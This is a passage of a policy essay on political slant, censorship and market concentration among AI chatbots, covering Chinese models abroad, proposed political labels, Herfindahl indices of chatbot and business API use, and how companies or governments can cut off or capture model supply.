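An American conservative who disliked ChatGPT's politics had fewer good alternatives than one would expect from the number of companies. In the 2026 test, the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's answers no longer leaned liberal overall, but neither side liked them much. Conservatives rated Grok's answers 0.60 on average, the same as GPT's, and Claude's 0.64. Switching from GPT to Grok for its politics would therefore have gained them nothing on average, while switching to Claude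 would have helped slightly, despite its liberal lean.

People don't need to leave a model if they regularly check it against another. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the X posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other false. Users who compared the two would often have learned that something was uncertain, but not which bot to believe. On a sample of 100 posts, each bot agreed with human fact-checkers only 55% to 58% of the time, although the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. Monthly user figures for a chatbot don't show how many people make such comparisons.

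### Chinese models abroad

Chinese models have spread abroad despite their well-publicized censorship, even though users outside China can choose among many uncensored models. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.AI were consistently among the ten most used developers on the marketplace OpenRouter in the second half of 2025. It also cites a count by the American investment firm a16z, in which 22 of the 50 generative AI apps with the most monthly users were Chinese, and 19 of those 22 were used mainly outside China. That count covers every kind of generative AI app, including ones that may rarely deal with politics.

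Price and capability seem to matter more to these users because they seldom ask about Chinese politics. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that a company's customers are more likely to ask a chatbot where their order is than to ask about Taiwan. A user in a DeepSeek forum dismissed China's internal affairs and wrote, "I would just like some computer plz". *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, also attributes the spread of Chinese models among developers to their efficiency, capability and low cost.

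This choice is sensible for each business but risky for the public. A company that uses Qwen to track parcels loses nothing if the model's answers about Hong Kong are evasive. But if Qwen's low price also makes it the usual basis for search tools and study aids, people who do ask about Hong Kong will get the same model. They may not know that the product runs on Qwen, in which case they can't decide to leave it.

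Businesses do switch when they have a commercial reason. Ramp, a financial services firm with more than 50,000 American business customers, estimated that 0.1% of US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. Its economist Ara Kharazian told ChinaFile that some had experimented with it and then moved to inexpensive, capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He didn't mention censorship as a reason. Ramp's estimate leaves out companies that download a Chinese model for free. Martin Casado of a16z estimated that 80% of the start-ups approaching his firm used a Chinese open model, though this is one investor's impression of an unusual group.

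Many governments, including those of Canada, Australia and Taiwan, have restricted DeepSeek, but mainly because of worries about data and national security. None of these figures shows how many more people would use Chinese models if they were uncensored. Censorship may have driven away some customers, especially publishers and schools, without preventing overall growth.

### Defaults and decensored copies

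Many people never choose a model. Google puts AI-written answers above its search results, and Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into its office software. The history of search suggests that such placement strongly affects what people use. In *United States v. Google* (2024), a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly through contracts that made it the default on phones and in browsers. Google paid more than $26 billion under such contracts in 2021, which would make little sense if most people readily changed their settings. Defaults may be weaker for AI because people can easily open another chatbot, but they first have to want a different answer.

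People have to look for decensored variants. Microsoft's decensored R1 lost its last provider on OpenRouter in December 2025, although DeepSeek's own models were still among the most used there. This may be partly because DeepSeek had released newer models by then. But anyone who repairs a model keeps facing this problem, because each new release attracts users with better performance and makes the repaired copy of the previous one look out of date. A variant could still be useful to researchers who want to compare it with the original, but it protects few ordinary users unless a popular product adopts it.

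### Would labels help?

Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings. It would show separate results for economic and social questions, or for attitudes towards the establishment, instead of one score. It would also describe the training data and the teams that developed and evaluated the model. Each country and language would have its own label, because a model may lean differently in different places. Fisher and colleagues leave open who should decide what goes on the labels.

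Such a label would help most with noticing that a model is steered. A school could learn from it that a model does well on American politics and badly on China before anyone there has asked the model about Tiananmen Square. Journalists and companies that choose models for many other people would also benefit, and they have more reason to read the label than someone with a single question.

A label is less likely to protect people while they use a slanted model. In the autocomplete experiments, warnings before or after the task didn't reduce the tool's influence. The warnings about ChatGPT did reduce its influence, perhaps because readers were told it favoured a party they disliked. But ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions in that experiment, so the warnings left people with more of their mistaken beliefs. An owner or a government could use false warnings to discredit an honest competitor.

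Labels should therefore report results from tests that others can repeat, and whoever issues them should be independent of both the provider and the government. A label that reads only "left" or "right" may encourage people to pick their own side. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but not to Perplexity's.

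### Letting users choose the slant

A provider could also let users set a model's outlook themselves, which Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality. Each user gets a version of the model that shares their outlook, so the company doesn't impose one view on everybody. The provider could retrain a small part of the model for each outlook or, more cheaply, store a separate system prompt for each user.

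It is uncertain how well such settings would work. In *Political Plasticity* (2026), Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues told models to answer as left-wing or right-wing political advisers, then asked them 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Instructions in the system prompt had little effect on most models, although two small versions of GPT-5 changed their answers markedly. Examples of politically slanted answers in the user's message worked better, especially for economic questions and in larger, newer models. But when they reversed the meaning of the questions, most models shifted in unexpected ways, so some of the change may have come from the form of the test.

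Settings like these help with disagreements about values, but they protect much less against capture, because the owner decides which settings to offer and can leave the same fact out of all of them. A Chinese chatbot could let users choose between socialist and free-market economics and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square under either setting.

The main objection to letting people choose an AI model's slant is that it produces echo chambers. Hall sees the appeal of offering models with different politics, since no company would then dictate values to everyone, but he asks whether it is good for people to use an AI that "only tells you things you already believe". Reviglio (2025) argues in *Making Media Pluralism Work in the Age of Algorithms* that giving people more options for how social media selects their posts doesn't guarantee that anyone sees more viewpoints, and that people can't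 be expected to look for variety if they don't know what they are missing. Stray and colleagues would rather have at least some AI models that opposing groups all trust than leave each group with a source of its own.

Defenders of choice can reply that a slant people knowingly choose is less dangerous than one an owner hides. Some evidence also suggests that a partisan model can still correct people on its own side. In the experiment where people picked their bot, most chose one that shared their politics. Their trust in false headlines fell by an average of 0.85 points when the bot correctly called them false, and their trust in true headlines rose by 1.09 points when the bot confirmed them. Trust fell less for false headlines that suited their politics.

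That reply depends on how He and colleagues built their bots. They told both bots to cite professional fact-checkers where possible, and both judged most headlines correctly. A company selling a partisan chatbot could leave that instruction out, and its customers might prefer it that way. Settings would be safer if they changed only the values a model argues from, and if outsiders could check that the model states the same facts under each setting.

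## Who controls the supply of models, and can the alternatives be cut off?

Anyone who gives up on a slanted chatbot needs another company to offer a better one. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, divides the AI industry into four layers, from the bottom up: chips, cloud computing, models, and the applications people use. Each layer depends on those below it, so a company or government can cut off a chatbot at a lower layer without dealing with its owner.

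### How concentrated is the use of chatbots?

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. With the shares in per cent,

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index *H* is close to zero in a market of many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 in a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by *H* gives the effective number of providers, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index. Five equal companies have 20% each, so *H* is 5 × 20² = 2,000 and the effective number is 5. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, according to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. An index of 1,800 corresponds to about 5.6 equal companies.

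Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's report, gives shares of worldwide web visits to seven assistants. In October 2026 ChatGPT received 56.6% of the visits, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. DeepSeek followed with 3.5% and Grok with 1.9%, while Perplexity had 0.8% and Microsoft's Copilot 0.7%. The index is

H = 56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² + 3.5² + 1.9² + 0.8² + 0.7² ≈ 3,968

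and 10,000/3,968 is about 2.5. Use of the seven assistants is therefore as concentrated as in a market of two and a half equal ones. The index can also be read as a probability. If two visits are picked at random, the chance that both went to the same assistant is about 40%.

A count of available models doesn't show how visits are divided among them. If 100 new chatbots split 1% of visits equally, the count would rise from 7 to 107, but the effective number would rise only from 2.52 to 2.57. Likewise, the hundreds of thousands of modified Qwen models on the web add little to pluralism unless people use them.

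The market was even more concentrated in February 2025, when ChatGPT had 76.5% of visits and the effective number was 1.7. Similarweb, the analytics firm that supplies Momentic's data, reports in *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) that Gemini took most of the share that ChatGPT lost between June 2025 and May 2026. It credits products that Google already owned, such as Search and Android. Newer companies can still gain share, as Anthropic did when it rose from 2.3% to 11.7% in the year to October 2026. But Anthropic had billions of dollars from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, while Perplexity's visits fell by 60% in the same year.

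Counts of web visits leave out phone apps and assistants built into other products, such as Meta AI inside WhatsApp. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses the same kind of data and attaches caveats to it. Other measures give quite different results. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate for web and app sessions combined, in which no rival reached 10%. eMarketer's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* counts monthly users and puts ChatGPT at 46.4%, Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3% in May 2026.

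Someone who opens ChatGPT fifty times a month and Gemini once counts as one monthly user of each. Session counts therefore better indicate how many answers a captured provider would give, while monthly user counts better indicate how many people already have a second chatbot to turn to.

### Business access

Most businesses that build AI products buy access to another company's model through an API. For 2025, Ramzanali and Rajan quote spending shares of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI, 21% for Google and 8% for Meta, which give an effective number of about 3.5 suppliers. These shares come from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic. OpenAI ranks first in a survey by another investor, a16z, with about 56% of large companies' spending (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*).

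The payments firm Slash has newer figures in *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026). OpenAI received 30% of its customers' spending on AI platforms, and all the platforms other than OpenAI and Anthropic received just over 2%, which leaves about 68% for Anthropic. The surveys cover different customers, so they don't establish which company leads, but in all of them a very small group of companies receives nearly all the spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI in 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier.

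| What is counted | Largest shares | Effective number of providers |
|---|---|---:|
| Web visits worldwide, October 2026 (Momentic) | ChatGPT 57%, Gemini 25%, Claude 12% | 2.5 |
| Web visits in the United States, October 2026 (Momentic) | ChatGPT 63%, Gemini 17%, Claude 15% | 2.2 |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | ChatGPT over 81% | About 1.5 |
| Monthly users, May 2026 (eMarketer) | ChatGPT 46%, Gemini 28%, Claude 10% | About 3.2 |
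| Business spending on model access, 2025 (Ramzanali and Rajan) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | About 3.5 |
| One payments firm's customers, July 2026 (Slash) | Anthropic about 68%, OpenAI 30% | About 1.8 |

For state capture it makes more sense to group the providers by home government, because one law can bind all the companies in a country. Six of Momentic's seven assistants are American, and together they have 96.4% of visits. The index is then 96.4² + 3.5² = 9,305, which is an effective number of 1.07. American courts would probably stop Washington from dictating answers to all six. But a user in a third country who distrusts the American government has only one much-visited alternative on the list, and it is Chinese. (Momentic leaves out Chinese-language assistants such as Doubao, which are very large in China.)

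The index doesn't measure how well people are protected. Few people would say that Russia is the safest from state capture of the 18 countries for which Momentic gives separate shares. Yet Russia has the highest effective number of them, 3.2, because DeepSeek gets almost a third of the visits there.

### Clouds and chips

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three major cloud services, which rent out the computers that most AI companies need. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that all three also design chips, offer their own models and sell applications. These cloud companies compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but also supply and partly own them. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both.

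The index counts Google and Anthropic as separate providers, but Anthropic isn't fully independent of Google because it relies on Google for both money and computers. Counting them as one provider would raise the index by 2 × 24.7 × 11.7 = 578 points and lower the effective number of providers from 2.5 to 2.2. That would overstate Google's control, since Google is a minority investor and doesn't run Anthropic.

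A cloud company can't easily slant the answers of a model it hosts, but it can decide which customers to serve first. America's Federal Trade Commission found that one large cloud company had prioritised the needs of a big model developer, its partner, over a start-up's access to leading chips. Some models are also tied to particular clouds. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5 was natively available only on Microsoft's cloud, and Claude only on Amazon's and Google's.

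Chips are probably the most concentrated layer. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips. A Herfindahl index of total chip sales would understate this concentration, because the $772 billion market that Ramzanali and Rajan cite includes chips for phones and cars.

The United States has exploited this dependence since October 2022, when it restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes how Chinese developers responded with models that need less computing power. The shortage may also have encouraged them to publish weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that companies short of chips find it hard to serve all their users while also training the next model. Publishing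 the weights lets other people serve some of those users on their own computers.

### Who makes strong open-weight models?

More than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful open-weight models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese models held 23 of the top 25 open-weight places on Chatbot Arena on 4 December 2025. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Alibaba had made nine of the 25 models and DeepSeek seven. The two models that weren't Chinese were French and American.

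If each release counts once, the effective number of developers is 4.1, but the effective number of home governments is only 1.2 (10,000 / (92² + 4² + 4²)), because 92% of the releases come from China. Beijing could therefore stop most of the supply with a single decision. These figures are based on the number of models released, not on how much they are used.

Two releases in late 2026 made the supply more varied. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). On 1 December Amazon released Ergo and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude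 Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

The best open-weight models are still Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones. How much this matters depends on the task. On Chatbot Arena in December 2025, the best Chinese open models were close enough to the leading closed ones that the site listed them as tied for first place. The gap is wider in difficult programming and in hacking, where an American and British government assessment that Webster cites rated recent Chinese models significantly behind. Although a model doesn't need to lead in either field to say accurately what happened in Beijing in 1989, most people choose a chatbot for their everyday work and ask it their political questions too.

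Open models are cheap to rent. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) covers a service that routes requests from software to different models. Open-weight models handled 29% of the service's text in June 2026 for just under 4% of the spending, so their average price for the same amount of text was about a tenth of the closed models'. DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that cheap Chinese models are already taking business customers from American ones.

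Few people can afford the hardware to run the most capable open models. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 15 chips. Storing each parameter in 8 bits would reduce that to eight chips, but this kind of compression brought back some of the censorship in R1 1776. Serving many people at once takes far more equipment, and Webster estimates that the hardware to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. Nearly everyone will therefore depend on a hosting company, which a government can also pressure.

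### When a company cuts the supply

In 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's direct access to some Claude models with no more than five days' notice. The notice came less than a month after press reports in early May that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Windsurf, a start-up that sells an AI tool for writing software, was earning about $100 million a year by April, and many of its customers used Claude through it. Some frustrated customers moved to competitors.

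Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said more directly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a deal worth $2.4 billion, and another start-up bought the rest of the company.

Anthropic's motive was commercial, and nobody has suggested that it objected to the output of Windsurf's product. But a provider could also cut off a news app for publishing unwelcome comparisons of its models' answers. Windsurf survived partly because it could offer other companies' models, and it later listed more than 20. A customer that relied entirely on one closed model would have been in much more trouble, because it would have had no copy of the model to fall back on.

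Developers of open models can't take back the copies people already have, but they can stop publishing new ones. Alibaba already keeps its commercial Qwen-Max closed. Publishing weights has brought Chinese companies attention, skilled staff and cloud customers, though Meinhardt and colleagues doubt these benefits will cover the cost indefinitely. They also warn that the Chinese government's support may not last. Licences can also restrict supply, as DeepSeek's V3 licence did by limiting redistribution and large-scale commercial use. R1 and Qwen3 came with standard open-source licences that allow almost anything, and Qwen3's licence, Apache 2.0, is expressly irrevocable.

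### When a government cuts the supply

China blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't offer it there. In Momentic's data for September 2026, ChatGPT still received 17.7% of visits from China to the seven assistants covered, presumably from people who use software to get around the block. In Turkey, where a court partly blocked Grok in 2025, Grok received 1.3% of visits in September 2026, while ChatGPT and Gemini together received 91.4%. A Turkish government that wanted to influence most of the answers people read would therefore need to pressure only two companies.

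Export rules can cut off users in other countries. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models under US export controls, and the suspension lasted until Washington lifted them. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

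The risk of capture depends partly on whether people can run a model themselves or only use it through its provider. Foreigners could go on using a Chinese chatbot through its own website, with the provider's instructions and filters in place. Beijing could more easily hold back the version they can run, inspect and retrain, because officials can refuse even a simplified licence.

Webster doesn't expect fear of dissidents to lead Beijing to close its models. People inside China who ran one would still have to reach an audience through platforms that the state monitors, and some political restrictions are already trained into the models. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt a closure. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness" but also asked for security and control. Webster concludes that the government hasn't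 yet decided how to balance these goals.

Governments can also punish a provider without blocking it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military supply chains. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation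 under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The ruling didn't cut off the public's access to Claude, whose web visits rose by 24% in October. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about Claude's political answers. It affects pluralism indirectly, because other providers have now seen how a quarrel with the government can hurt a company. A company with large public contracts might well decide that a chatbot critical of the administration isn't worth the trouble. The majority's reasoning also supports the case for open weights, since a developer can't alter a model that a customer runs on its own machines.

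### How long does a downloaded model stay useful?

| How the supply is cut | Example | A copy that someone has already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| A developer stops publishing weights | Alibaba keeps Qwen-Max closed | Still works, but no newer version follows |
| A developer withdraws access | Anthropic and Windsurf | Doesn't exist if the model is closed |
| A state blocks a service | ChatGPT in China; Grok, in part, in Turkey | Still works, though offering it to the public may be illegal |
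| A state restricts exports | China's draft of October 2026 | Still works; the draft exempts what is already public |
| A state punishes a provider | The Pentagon and Anthropic | Still works unless the state also bans its use |

DeepSeek R1 gives some idea of how quickly a model ages. In the Chatbot Arena ranking of December 2025, more than ten months after its release, R1 scored 1,373 and the best open-weight model scored 1,442. The scores work like chess ratings, so a difference of 69 points implies that voters would prefer the newer model with a probability of

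1 / (1 + 10^(−69/400)) ≈ 0.60

A model that loses 60% of comparisons with the best of its kind is still good to talk to. But R1 had fallen further behind on harder work, scoring 48 on an index of ten technical tests, against 66 for Kimi K2 Thinking. If new releases stopped, a downloaded model that was six months behind the leaders would be a year and a half behind them a year later.

A model's knowledge ends with its training data. Its account of a massacre in 1989 will be as good in five years as it is today, but within months it may be useless for questions about a current election unless it can search the web. People may lose access to a model well before it is out of date, as happened when the last listed host dropped Microsoft's repaired version of R1.

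### Equal access for customers

Ramzanali and Rajan want a law against the kind of treatment Windsurf received. They call their proposal neutrality, meaning neutrality between customers rather than political positions. The law would forbid a company that sells access to its model from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers, or in favour of its own products, in access, price, speed or quality. The company could still offer different tiers of service at different prices, and could refuse customers over unlawful activity, fraud, security risks or the AI efforts of hostile countries.

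The FTC could try to impose such a rule under its existing powers, courts could order it as a remedy in antitrust cases, or companies could adopt it voluntarily. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress, because an FTC rule would end up in litigation and companies have little incentive to restrain themselves. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Brookings, 2026), Ramzanali and Wheeler compare the duty to older ones on railways and telephone companies. The European Union's Digital Markets Act contains similar rules for large online platforms, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

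Sceptics think the market is already solving the problem, because a leading company can lose its position whenever a rival builds a better model. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, which gives this view some support. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of temporary monopolies can do as much harm as a permanent one. Their reply is strong for political answers, since a provider that leads for only six months may lead during an election campaign.

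A better objection from model developers is that an equal-access law could force a company to sell to a rival that wants to copy its model through distillation, and to share scarce computing power with that rival's customers. A government could also stretch the law's exceptions for "security risks" or "hostile countries" to cover companies it dislikes.

An equal-access law would also not prohibit an owner from slanting a model's answers, as long as every customer got the same slant. It would mainly help services that offer several models side by side, because a provider that feared comparison couldn't refuse to supply them.

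### Merger control

American authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the Herfindahl index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a company with over 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger of two firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² is larger than *a*² + *b*² by that amount.

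In the United States, Gemini had 16.5% of web visits in October 2026 and Claude 14.8%. If Google bought Anthropic, the index would rise by 2 × 16.5 × 14.8 = 488 from about 4,460, and the presumption would apply. If Google bought Grok, which had 2.6%, the index would rise by only 86 and the presumption wouldn't apply. Yet that purchase would remove one of the few widely known chatbots whose owner's politics differ sharply from those of the other owners. A court might define the market differently, but the example shows that small, distinctive providers count for little in a test designed for prices.

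Companies can also combine without an ordinary merger. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and the largest technology companies hold stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramzanali and Wheeler expected in May 2026 that SpaceX, which owns xAI, would buy Cursor, the leading independent AI coding tool. The purchase wouldn't change the index for chatbots, because Cursor is in a different layer of the industry, but it would give Cursor a reason to favour Grok over other companies' models.

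A government can use its power to approve mergers to capture the companies involved. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's takeover of Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. A government could ask an AI company for similar promises about its chatbot. Merger control therefore protects pluralism best when independent courts can review the decisions and their conditions.

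### Publicly funded models

A government can also pay for a model that anyone may use. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus. They published its training data and methods as well as its weights, so outsiders can check what the developers left out of pretraining, which they can't do with Qwen or most other open-weight models. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and takes up 140 gigabytes in 16 bits. Two high-end chips can hold that with room to spare, so a university or a newspaper could run it without millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

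One good argument against public models is that a government that pays for a model can threaten to stop paying. Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the cheapest kind to capture. Publishing everything, including the model and its training data, reduces this danger without removing it. If a later government pushed for a slanted version, outsiders could compare its training data with the old data and keep using the earlier copy, but they would need their own money to keep that copy up to date.

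The other argument is that few people will use a model much weaker than the commercial ones. Apertus was well behind the leading models when it came out, and Mistral's Large 4 has about 14 times as many parameters as Apertus. Ramzanali and Wheeler write that building a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a public developer would have to keep spending heavily to stay close to the leading models.

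Public money might achieve more by keeping existing models available. A library, a university or a public broadcaster could host several open-weight models from different countries, including repaired copies that commercial hosts have dropped, and let people ask them all the same question. This would cost much less than training a new model, but it would still depend on Mistral, Amazon, Alibaba and others continuing to publish weights worth hosting.
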